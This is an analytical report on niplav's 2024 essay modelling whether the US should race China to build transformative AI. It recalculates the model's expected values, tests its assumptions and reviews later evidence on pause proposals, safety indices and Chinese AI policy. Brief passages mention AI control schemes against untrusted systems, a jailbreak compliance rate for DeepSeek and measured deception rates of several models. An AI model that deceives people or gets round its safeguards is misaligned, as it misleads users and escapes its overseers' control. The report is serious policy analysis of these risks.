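# niplav's argument that an AI race with China can be better than not racing

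## The question the post asks

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* is an essay that the pseudonymous writer niplav published on 2 July 2024 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites that host much of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI. niplav uses a small computer simulation to examine whether the United States should race China to build very powerful AI or leave its development to China. Racing came out slightly ahead, which surprised niplav. Campaigning for a single international AI project came out ahead of racing, provided the campaign had about a 20% chance of success.

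The race is to build transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Other writers in this debate prefer the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), for AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, or "superintelligence", for AI that far exceeds them. Niplav's calculation does not depend on which definition is used.

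The essay is a dialogue. Abdullah wants to pause the development of transformative AI because advanced AI might disempower humanity. Benjamin answers that if the US pauses, China will build it first, which would be bad. Abdullah replies that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system (make it reliably pursue what its makers intend), so it hardly matters who builds it: "I'd rather not race to be the first person to kill everyone." Benjamin then accuses Abdullah of shifting from claiming that disaster is plausible to claiming that it is certain.

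Benjamin has a point. If disaster is certain, it makes no difference who wins, and racing only brings it sooner. But humanity survives in many futures if disaster is merely plausible, and the winner may matter a good deal in those. How much weight each consideration deserves depends on how likely disaster is and how much the surviving futures differ, and neither character has given numbers. Niplav finds such conversations frustrating and would rather hear one in which Abdullah concedes the point, cries "Calculemus!" ("let us calculate", Leibniz's motto for settling disputes) and spends the rest of the essay building the simulation, with the code in the middle of the speeches.

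### The debate behind the dialogue

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had made Abdullah's position a public one about a year earlier. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

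Benjamin's objection came up almost at once. Nine days later the institute answered in the *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. The second answer is reasonable for a six-month pause, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks making TAI safe will take years.

Longer pauses were the subject of a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised on the EA Forum in September 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised it the following month in *Pause For Thought*. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and they still could not agree on what a pause was or whether one would help. China appears in most of the positions Alexander describes:

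- A simple pause of fixed length, if China ignores it, leaves the US where it was before, with a smaller lead.
- A "surgical" pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the lead over China. With a lead of two years, the ideal pause is a shade under two years. The difficulty is that nobody may know when that moment has come or how large the lead is.
- A total stop needs either a diplomatic miracle or some form of coercion against countries that carry on.
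- Nora Belrose, who opposed pausing, argued that progress in the countries outside a pause would set a deadline for ending it, and that political pressure would mount to lift it early.

David Manheim, who favoured a pause with regulation, came to think that most of the disagreement was about predictions and only a little about values. If Manheim is right, estimates could narrow the dispute. Niplav's complaint about missing numbers is not quite fair to everyone involved, because Alexander gave some. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without advanced AI ends in death or steep decline within a century at more than 50%. But there was no model that turned these figures into a comparison between policies.

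The best-known statement of Benjamin's side at the time was *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a month earlier, in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the case for winning the race. The argument starts from military power. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years in AI could be equally decisive, perhaps even against an opponent with nuclear weapons.

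Aschenbrenner also didn't think the US could count on staying ahead. He argued that China could already make adequate chips, had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the whole US has, and could steal the key algorithms from poorly secured American labs. If China won, its rulers could dominate other countries and also make their rule permanent, using a robotic army and police that never disobey and AI that checks every citizen for dissent. They might not face the risk of a coup or revolt, as past dictatorships always did.

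Aschenbrenner also took the danger from AI itself seriously, and saw it as another reason to be ahead. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country can use some of it for safety, for example by slowing down for six months at a critical point. He considered an early treaty with China "fanciful", because each side would know that a secret sprint of a few months could win everything, and would expect the other to know it too. He thought the US should offer China a deal when the US is clearly about to win. His case is more careful than Benjamin's, but in the chapter he gives no probability of catastrophe and describes the odds of a treaty only as "slim". niplav's calculation requires both probabilities, among other quantities.

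Both camps have continued to argue for their positions. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its letter with a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It has 134,015 signatures. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said it hoped democracies would secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China.

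### Three options on one scale

To compare policies, niplav uses expected value, which is the average value of a policy's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose a policy has a one in four chance of leading to extinction, which is worth 0, and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.8. Its expected value is three quarters of 0.8, or 0.6.

In niplav's essay, p(doom) is the probability that building TAI causes human extinction or an equally final loss of humanity's future. It differs between the options because niplav assumes that developers take more risks when hurried.

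Niplav is unsure of nearly every input, so gives most of them as a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value at random for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the expected value, and their spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. Even a hundred thousand draws would not correct a bad input, such as a wrong guess by niplav about China.

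Niplav assigns a value of 0 to extinction and an average value of 1 to a future in which humanity survives and an international consortium builds TAI without time pressure. A gap of 0.01 between two options is therefore worth as much as a one-percentage-point higher chance of that future instead of extinction. Niplav claims only that such a future would be better than extinction, and admits to being "anxiously uncertain" about that. The 1 is a reference point and doesn't imply that the future would be the best available, or even acceptable.

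The options are these:

- Racing: the US builds TAI as soon as it can, in competition with China. Either country may win.
- Ceding: the US stays out, and China builds TAI first with certainty. It takes somewhat longer than it would in a race and is somewhat more careful.
- Advocating an international project: the US stays out of the race and tries to persuade its allies and China to join the consortium, for instance by showing them "model organisms" of alignment failure, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. If the persuasion fails, the outcome is the same as under ceding.

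Niplav calls the second option "not racing", and the essay at first describes it as a more active policy in which the US urges other countries not to build TAI, possibly uses force, and shares its alignment research. The calculation includes very little of this. In it, the US drops out and China always builds TAI, so "ceding" is a more accurate name.

### The consortium

The idea of the international project comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), who proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy et al. suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, which they thought appropriate for the frontier models of the time. Cloud-computing companies would have to refuse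 larger jobs, and members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

The consortium would put safety before speed. Researchers would first try to build systems about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and only then move slowly towards more capable ones. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would be among the most secure on Earth. Any country could join, and a core incentive would be a say in the direction of AI for states that a race would otherwise sideline. As a further incentive, all members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

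Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need less computing power, so the threshold would have to keep falling. One central laboratory may also make slower progress on safety than many independent ones. They don't address the largest difficulty, which is whether such a moratorium is politically feasible. They sketch a possible route, in which the US and a small group of other countries impose national bans that later become the basis of a treaty. The US might then have to leave the race before China had agreed to anything, which is roughly the gamble that niplav's third option describes.

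In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) repeats the proposal and adds an emergency "kill switch" that would let governments halt the training of a dangerous model or withdraw one already in use.

Niplav keeps the proposal's monopoly and lack of hurry, but assumes that the consortium eventually builds TAI, about two decades later than a racing US would and with a small remaining risk of catastrophe. Hausenloy and colleagues allow that it might never build TAI, because nobody can show that it is safe. They also leave open how likely China is to join. Niplav avoids having to estimate this by working out how likely it would have to be for the attempt to beat racing.

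### What niplav claims

In the simulation, racing does slightly better than ceding. Advocacy does slightly worse than racing if China has a 10% chance of joining the consortium, and better if the chance is 20%. Abdullah, who began the conversation in favour of a pause, reacts to the first result with "…huh. I didn't expect this", and moves towards the view that a race can be beneficial.

The claim is narrower than the title may suggest. Racing beats only the option in which the US withdraws and gets nothing in return, and niplav does not call a race good. Before running any numbers, niplav ranks the possible futures by value. A consortium-led future comes first, followed by the US building TAI without a race, the US winning a race, China building TAI without a race, China winning a race, and, far below all of these, extinction. The simulation's options do not include the second-ranked future,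 in which the US builds TAI first without rushing. The level of danger in the model is also well below niplav's personal estimate.

niplav says the essay was meant to get people to think about how good or bad Chinese TAI would be, and to "get them to quantify" it, rather than to settle the question. niplav asks readers to "criticize and calculate", and the essay includes the code so that they can put in their own numbers. Benjamin is the first to accept the invitation. He says a 10% chance for the consortium does not sound crazy, but 20% is too high to be believable, and the kind of distribution that Abdullah chose for the value of the future looks "questionable at best".

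## How the model reaches its result

niplav's code draws hundreds of thousands of random samples, but the average result depends on so few numbers that a reader can check it with a pocket calculator. The model has four possible futures, which differ in who builds TAI and under what conditions. For each one niplav chose a p(doom) and a value for the future if humanity survives. The last column multiplies that value by the chance of survival.

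| Who builds TAI | Mean value if humanity survives | Mean p(doom) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, after winning a race | 0.95 | 10% | 0.855 |
| China, after winning a race | 0.80 | 20% | 0.64 |
| China, after the US cedes | 0.85 | 15% | 0.722 |
| MAGIC | 1 | 2% | 0.98 |

The p(doom) figures are the means of beta distributions, which suit an unknown probability because every draw lies between 0 and 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). For a US that wins the race, niplav set *a* = 2 and *b* = 18, so the mean is 10%. For China in a race, niplav set *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 6, so the mean is 20%. The draws for China are more scattered because niplav knows less about the competence of its government and researchers.

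The model draws each value from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a draw from the mean, is 0.25 for a US victory, 0.5 for a Chinese victory, 0.45 for China after the US cedes, and 0.1 for MAGIC. Some of these distributions are wide enough to produce values below 0, which represent futures worse than extinction. This happens in about 5% of draws for a Chinese victory in the race, 3% for China after the US cedes, and almost never for a US victory.

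A hand calculation can use only the means, because niplav draws the danger and the value independently, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The shortcut would fail if, for example, governments that were careless about safety also tended to make worse use of the future.

### What the dates do

For the arrival dates of TAI, niplav started from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In 2020, her median for the first year in which anyone could afford to train TAI was 2052, and she later moved it to 2037. If the US races, 70% of the draws for its arrival date come from a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and the other 30% come from one centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years. The median is about 2037. China gets the same two curves one year later, because niplav thought China was about a year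 behind.

(In the simulation China's mean date came out as 2043 and the American one as 2044, the wrong way round. niplav's comment is "Skill issue, probably." The exact means are 2042.5 for the US and 2043.5 for China, as intended.)

If the US cedes, China takes four years longer than it would in a race. A commenter on LessWrong asked why MAGIC, with its delay of about twenty years, would be so much slower than China would be without a race. niplav answered that MAGIC would probably accept large delays for safety.

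None of these delays affects the result. The dates matter only because they determine which country reaches TAI first in each draw of the race. Moving every date in the model ten years earlier would not change the value of racing, ceding or MAGIC. niplav calculates how many more years people would have before TAI under ceding, but doesn't assign those years a value, because that would depend on whether life is better before or after TAI. niplav expects life to be far better afterwards, but has some doubt because the Neolithic revolution may have been bad for the people who lived through it. If that expectation is right, MAGIC's twenty extra years before TAI count against it, though anyone who dreads TAI should count them in its favor.

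### Racing against ceding

The calculation below is this report's, not niplav's, and uses only the published inputs. It starts with the win probability, the chance that the US arrives before China. niplav draws the two countries' dates separately, each from either the early curve or the late one, which gives four cases.

| US date from | China's date from | Share of draws | US arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
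| early curve | early curve | 49% | 56% |
| early curve | late curve | 21% | 90% |
| late curve | early curve | 21% | 12% |
| late curve | late curve | 9% | 51% |

Weighted by their shares, these give the US a win probability of about 53%. Racing is therefore worth

0.533 × 0.855 + 0.467 × 0.64 ≈ 0.755,

and ceding is worth 0.722. The simulation gives 0.754 and 0.722.

The post first prints the race result under the name `non_race_val`. The same mean appears further down under the correct name, `race_val`, so the first label is a mistake and does not change the conclusion. The printed code also needs small repairs before it will run. For example, it defines `us_race_val` but then calls `val_us_race_val`.

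The gap of 0.03 is too large to be explained by sampling error, since with 100,000 draws the random error in each average is only about 0.001. But it is small compared with the uncertainty about how any one future would turn out, which has a standard deviation of about 0.35 for racing and 0.40 for ceding. niplav also points out that neither option stochastically dominates the other, meaning that neither offers the better chance of a good outcome at every threshold for "good". Ceding gives more draws than racing that are better than the average MAGIC future, and about as many that are worse than extinction.

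In this model, racing is a gamble between a US victory worth 0.855 and a Chinese one worth 0.64. Ceding gives 0.722 for certain. The gamble is worth taking if the US wins often enough, and the break-even win probability is

(0.722 − 0.64) / (0.855 − 0.64) ≈ 38%.

On these inputs, the US could lose three races out of five and still do slightly better by racing than by staying out.

### The threshold for MAGIC

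If a campaign for the consortium fails, the US ends up with the same outcome as if it had ceded. In niplav's simulation, campaigning scores 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, just below racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance.

Advocacy does as well as racing when its chance of success is about 12.5%. niplav tested no values between 10% and 20%. With no chance of success, advocacy scores 0.032 less than racing. Each added percentage point moves 1% of the probability from a future worth 0.722 to one worth 0.98, a gain of about 0.0026. The threshold is much closer to the 10% that Benjamin accepts than to the 20% he rejects. The calculation would be different if the US went back to racing after a failed campaign.

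### Two separate forecasts, or one forecast and a lead

The most consequential objection to the model's mechanics is that it makes separate draws for the two countries. Most of the uncertainty about when TAI will arrive comes from not knowing how hard it is to build, and that difficulty is the same for both countries. If TAI turns out to need an enormous amount of computing power, it will arrive late in both. But in niplav's model, 42% of the draws put one country on the early curve and the other on the late one, as if TAI could be easy to build in one country and hard in the other. In those draws, the country on the early curve nearly always wins, often by decades, so the one-year American lead hardly affects the result.

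niplav saw the problem while writing. The post says that comparing the two dates is "not quite correct" and makes the distance between the countries too large, and that this might affect the outcome slightly.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested fixing the model by drawing a date for the US and setting China's one year later, plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one year. China then wins only if the noise makes its date more than a year earlier, which happens in about 16% of draws. This raises the US win probability from 53% to 84%. Racing is now worth about 0.82, which triples its advantage over ceding, and the threshold for MAGIC rises from 12.5% to about 38%. (The break-even win probability is the same number by coincidence.) A campaign with a 20% chance of success was better than racing in the post but is now worse.

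The win probability rises mainly because the two countries' dates are directly linked. If both countries were on the same curve, early or late, but their dates were otherwise drawn separately, the probability would rise only to 54%, because a one-year lead is small compared with the spread of five years or more in each country's date.

niplav agreed that the commenter's version sounded much better, and asked whether it would at least reduce the variance. It would, by about a third. Later niplav reported having changed the model so that China's date depends on the American one, and said that the values "didn't change perceptibly". That does not agree with the hand calculation, in which the commenter's repair raises the value of racing by 0.07, about twice the original gap between racing and ceding.

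### How large is the lead?

Once the dates are linked, the model's result depends a good deal on niplav's guess of one year. By late 2026, that guess could be compared with measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models. This gap is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because Chinese companies publish the weights (the learned parameters) of many of their best models for anyone to run, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed.

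Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out a month before. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

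All of these estimates are shorter than a year. The table shows what they would mean for the model if China's lag at the finish line were the same as today's and the noise stayed at the one year the commenter proposed.

| China's average lag | US win probability | Value of racing | MAGIC must succeed with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 0.77 | 18% |
| 4 months | 63% | 0.78 | 21% |
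| 6½ months | 71% | 0.79 | 27% |
| 1 year | 84% | 0.82 | 38% |
| 2 years | 98% | 0.85 | 50% |

Racing comes out better than ceding in every row. With the other inputs unchanged, China would have to lead the US by about three and a half months for ceding to come out better. The threshold for MAGIC is much more sensitive to the size of the lead. At some odds, someone who believes the US leads by three months should campaign for the consortium, while someone who believes it leads by a year should not.

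The shorter lags need some caution because they compare released models, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The real lead is larger than it looks if American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if they release them sooner. The lead when TAI is developed may also differ from the lead today. One commenter on the post expected China's shortage of hardware to delay it by additional years, unless TAI needs little more computing power than the models of 2024 did. Figures on chips give this some support: Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. It is hard to convert this sevenfold advantage into months, but it suggests that a lag of three months in released models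 may understate the American lead.

The US's chance of winning the race depends as much on the uncertainty about its lead as on the size of the lead. With a three-month lead, the chance is 60% if the uncertainty is a year and 84% if it is three months. None of the published estimates of the lead include this uncertainty. In the model, a wider lead can only make racing look better, because the US has no way to use its lead to improve safety.

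### Bell curves and false precision

Benjamin's last objection was to the use of normal distributions for the value of the future, where he thinks lognormal ones would be far better. A lognormal quantity is always positive and has a long right tail, so most futures would be modest, a few enormously good, and none worse than extinction. niplav also had doubts. If the coming century has an outsized influence on what follows, the value of the future might have a heavy tail, but niplav could not tell whether it should be on the good or bad side, and settled for a symmetrical distribution.

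If the means stay where niplav put them, the choice of distribution doesn't change the expected values. The average of the products depends only on the averages of the inputs, so a lognormal with a mean of 0.95 gives the same expected value as a normal with a mean of 0.95. The medians and the share of terrible futures would change.

Benjamin's objection has some force for people who do not think in means. Many people, asked how good a Chinese-led future would be, would picture a typical one, which is closer to a median. The mean of a lognormal is higher than its median, and the difference grows with the spread. Suppose that niplav's values are medians, and that each lognormal is about as wide, relative to its centre, as the normal it replaces. The two Chinese futures have the widest spreads, so their means rise the most. With the original win probability of 53%, racing is then worth about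 0.835 and ceding 0.831, so racing's advantage almost disappears. Whoever fills in the model has to decide whether such long upward tails are believable.

Another commenter agreed that racing can be beneficial across many possible futures but objected to using numbers at all. This commenter thought niplav had picked so many of them arbitrarily that the exercise showed the futility of treating the question numerically. The commenter also said that the exercise suffered from "false precision" and that simply ranking the possible futures might work just as well. niplav replied that calculating an expected value requires probabilities as well as values, and that a ranking leaves out the probabilities. On precision, niplav cited a 2017 essay by Scott Alexander and added that trying harder to estimate something probably doesn't make the estimate worse.

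niplav is right about the ranking. It places China after ceding below a US victory in a race and above a Chinese one. Racing is a gamble between the top and the bottom of those three, ceding delivers the middle, and no ranking can settle whether to take such a gamble. Two people who agree on the order can disagree on the policy, because one thinks the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best and the other thinks it is nearly as bad as the worst.

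The charge of false precision is fairer when applied to the size of the gap between racing and ceding. The post prints its averages to sixteen decimal places, but niplav chose most of the means behind them in steps of 0.05, and changing one mean by a single step can reverse the result. If China's future after ceding has a value of 0.90 instead of 0.85, ceding is worth 0.765, more than the 0.755 for racing. Ceding would still be worth less than racing if China's date were tied to the American one with a lag of one year, because racing would then be worth 0.82.

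## The assumptions about danger and about the winner's values

Once the win probability is fixed, the choice between racing and ceding depends on six numbers, all of which niplav chose by judgement. Three describe danger, and three describe how good the future would be if humanity survives. The table shows the value each of four of these numbers would need for ceding to do as well as racing, with the other inputs unchanged. The last column uses the linked dates from the LessWrong comment, which raise the American win probability from 53% to 84%.

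| Input | niplav's figure | Break-even, original dates | Break-even, linked dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) if the US wins a race | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| p(doom) after ceding | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| Value of a US-led future | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Value of a China-led future after ceding | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With the original dates, a small change in any of the four assumptions would be enough to change the result. A difference of six percentage points in p(doom) is small in this debate. A footnote to the post gives niplav's personal estimate as about 55%, about 45 points above the 10% in the first row.

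### Effort and difficulty

niplav picked 10% for an American victory in the race without giving a reason. The figure for China is 20% because the alignment problem seemed to get less attention there, and because much of the East Asian discussion of AI focused on consciousness, which niplav considers a distraction from the risk of extinction.

niplav did not want to go above 20%, mainly because success at alignment seems to depend on whether the problem is easy, and is "not very elastic to human effort". If the problem is easy, even a careless developer probably solves it, and if it is very hard, a careful one probably fails. niplav also thought that the Chinese state behaves more like a single agent than the American one. If Xi Jinping came to see AI as a threat to human survival, that view could spread through the government and lead to strong constraints, while an American president who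 reached the same view would start a partisan fight. Two weaker reasons are China's response to Covid and an education system that favours science and engineering. Xi studied chemical engineering, and niplav thinks it is hard to delegate the job of telling real technical solutions from false ones.

Once the US cedes the race, China is in less of a hurry and can spend more on alignment. niplav therefore lowered the risk estimate by five percentage points, to 15%.

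In this model, a race doesn't make catastrophe more likely, although that is the usual objection to racing. The danger is 10% if the US wins and 20% if China does, or 14.7% overall, compared with 15% for ceding. With the linked dates, the overall danger from racing falls to 11.6%.

A commenter on LessWrong told niplav, "You assume the conclusion". The commenter argued that races are bad because they favour contestants who put less effort into alignment, and that this objection to racing fails if effort hardly matters. niplav replied that effort does matter in the inputs, where leaving the race lowers China's p(doom) by five points and the consortium lowers it to 2%. niplav added that it had perhaps been a mistake to emphasise the claim about effort so much, since the numbers were "actually quite elastic". The true effect could be larger still, but niplav's intuition was that it isn't.

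The numbers bear niplav out, but they also show how the model cancels the effect of effort. Ceding ends the race, which makes China five points safer. It also gives up the chance that the US wins, and niplav rates an American victory ten points safer than a Chinese one. Suppose instead that both countries would be equally careless in a race, at 20% each. Ceding then wins by 0.72 to 0.70. At 10% each, with ceding at 5%, it wins by 0.81 to 0.79. So on the original dates, racing comes out ahead only if American developers are a good deal safer than Chinese ones under the same pressure. (With the linked dates racing stays slightly ahead in both cases, because the US usually wins and niplav values its future more highly.)

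Another commenter, who had built a similar model, doubted the ordering. They thought racing was very bad for safety and that American leaders were handling it poorly, so China without a race would be safer than the US after winning one, though they called this "pretty debatable". Lowering the figure for ceding from 15% to 10%, the same as for an American victory, is enough to put ceding ahead by 0.01. In the commenter's own model, racing was bad unless the parameters were given contorted values. But the commenter had not thought much about how the model was built and allowed that it might contain unfair assumptions.

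niplav's answer included a disclosure that matters more than the exchange itself. niplav's own p(doom) was by then about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and about 45% without a race. niplav expected the more obvious precautions to deal with some of the danger, such as models whose reasoning people can read and control schemes that limit what an untrusted system can do. The remaining danger would lie in worlds where the obvious precautions don't help and the problem is "genuinely hard". niplav concluded that racing is "pretty bad for safety", and had used lower numbers in the post to take the perspective of the median reader.

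With a p(doom) of 60% if either side wins a race and 45% if the US cedes, racing is worth 0.35 and ceding 0.47. Linking the dates does not help racing much, and even a guaranteed American victory would be worth only 0.38. niplav's "no race" may not mean ceding. It could mean a world in which nobody hurries, which might well be safer than one in which China builds TAI alone. But ceding is worth more than racing as long as its p(doom) is below about 59%, so the ambiguity would change the result only if ceding were far more dangerous than a world in which nobody hurries. The post's title therefore describes what follows from an imagined reader's beliefs, since niplav's own beliefs favour ceding when put through the same model.

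### Safety practice in the two countries

The gap between American and Chinese developers is the easiest part of the danger estimate to check. Most of the evidence is about what companies publish, and Chinese companies publish few safety results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine models had results by launch. The companies may have run tests in private, and the count includes years when few developers anywhere published such results.

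The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison with American companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. The index's category closest to p(doom) is "existential safety".

| Company | Country | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | F |
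| Z.ai | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F |
| xAI | US | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |

The ninth company, Mistral, is French and also failed. The three leading American companies are ahead of all the Chinese ones, which supports the direction of niplav's gap but not clearly its size. No company did better than D+ on existential safety, and a D+ against an F does not obviously mean half the risk of extinction. The grades also depend largely on disclosure, so a careful but secretive company would score worse than it deserves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey.

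Tests of the models themselves give mixed results. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American reference models. This difference concerns misuse by people more than loss of control over AI. In June 2026, a writer on LessWrong looked for signs that Chinese models are more deceptive and found few. In the most recent comparison the writer cites, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%, while two open models from OpenAI had rates of 47% and 59%.

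niplav's hope that China might take a coherent stance on AI risk has come partly true. The starting point was low. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from October 2025, reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of safety pledges, had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy everywhere. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators care mainly about politically sensitive content. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, as *AI Safety in China #24* records.

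There were more signs of concern about AI safety in China in the autumn of 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's regular briefing, *AI Safety in China*, include a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. In September, Xi said in Washington that AI "must be kept under human control". But Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, also notes that China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that the government had raised the subject but hadn't settled on a position.

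Meanwhile, the safer country, the United States, has become less safe in one respect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain red lines, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Niplav's critics had this effect of competition in mind. It is some reason to think that a 10% risk is too low for an American victory in a race, although many of the competitors are other American companies, which would still be competing without China.

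All of this evidence comes from companies in competition, so it has little bearing on the 15%, which applies to China with nobody to race against. The June 2026 LessWrong post has the most interesting argument on that point, taken from Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The argument is that a ruling party preoccupied with its own power would see a datacentre full of superhuman minds as something like an invasion, and would want to stop it. On this view, the Party would be more likely to prevent a rogue AI if it cared more about keeping power.

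As evidence that China will put other goals ahead of speed, the writer points out that it has refused Nvidia's H200 chips in order to build up its own chip industry, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Neither decision was about rogue AI, so they support the argument only indirectly. The writer also mentions Chernobyl. Officials under an authoritarian government may hide a problem or fix it superficially, and someone who discovers a problem can report it to superiors but not to the public. But part of the pressure to keep quiet would come from the race, and ceding would remove that part. If the Party's caution brought p(doom) after ceding down to 5%, ceding would be worth 0.81, which is above the original 0.755 for racing but just below the 0.82 that racing is worth with linked dates.

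### What a China-led future is worth

If all surviving futures had the same value, racing and ceding would differ only in their danger, 14.7% against 15%, and racing's advantage would shrink from 0.03 to about 0.003. On the original dates, about nine-tenths of racing's advantage therefore comes from niplav's view that an American-led future is better than a China-led one. niplav holds this view only mildly, rating a China-led future at 0.80 after a race and 0.85 without one, which is higher than many readers will expect.

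niplav thinks extinction is probably far worse than Chinese rule. niplav also expects nearly all governments to do poorly at what niplav considers most important, settling the reachable universe after a long period of moral reflection. American voters might not have much say anyway, since niplav gives a 35% chance that the people controlling American transformative AI would ignore the public and take power for themselves. Who wins may also not matter in the long run. niplav quotes someone who asks whether a visitor to Europe today would notice if Carthage had won the Punic Wars.

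Other reasons concern China as it is now. Daily life for an average citizen doesn't seem bad to niplav, who would not give up 10% of a lifespan to avoid it, and China's economic growth has lifted a vast number of people out of poverty. Xi doesn't seem to niplav to be as callous as the worst dictators in history. niplav also says, wrongly, that the People's Republic has not started any wars; it invaded Vietnam in 1979. niplav calls the genocide of the Uyghurs a "glaring exception" and leaves quantifying it for another time. niplav is also uneasy about how far China would try to control the rest of the world, and mentions the conquest of Tibet. The extra 0.05 without a race accounts for having time to reflect on moral questions, consult the Chinese population and reverse attempts to seize power.

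Several of these reasons show only that a China-led future is better than extinction, which few people in this debate dispute. The model depends on how a China-led future compares with an American-led one, and niplav's 35% chance of a seizure of power weakens the case for racing on that comparison. Suppose an American-led future is worth 0.95 if the public keeps its say, but only 0.80, the same as a Chinese victory, if someone seizes power. The average American-led future is then worth about 0.90, and racing's lead over ceding falls below 0.01.

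The remark about Carthage is the weakest of the reasons. A commenter on LessWrong answered that if Carthage had won and then built a superhuman AI aligned to its values, we would probably notice. Past victors could not make their values permanent, but a victor with TAI might be able to.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, October 2025), an EA Forum post, examines the question at greater length and reaffirms a preference for an American lead. OscarD concedes to niplav's side that average welfare might be fairly high, since a party that no one can overthrow has less need to police speech, and superintelligence could help a planned economy avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. But OscarD worries that such a future would still miss most of the value available, because the best futures probably require moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and liberal societies are better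 at producing such ideas and taking them seriously. OscarD blames China's system of government rather than its culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and does much better in this respect.

OscarD also expects less work on alignment under a Chinese lead, partly because that lead would be narrow and both countries would race recklessly. This reason applies to a Chinese victory in a race but not to ceding, where China has no rival close behind.

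The comments under OscarD's post are less sure that the US is the better winner:

- Wei Dai, who is torn and may slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future, pointed out that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is also more prominent in the West. David Althaus replied with a survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents, and 10–14% of American ones, consistently endorsed such punishment. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese answers were noisier. One of the researchers answered that the headline results held up with or without the attention checks.
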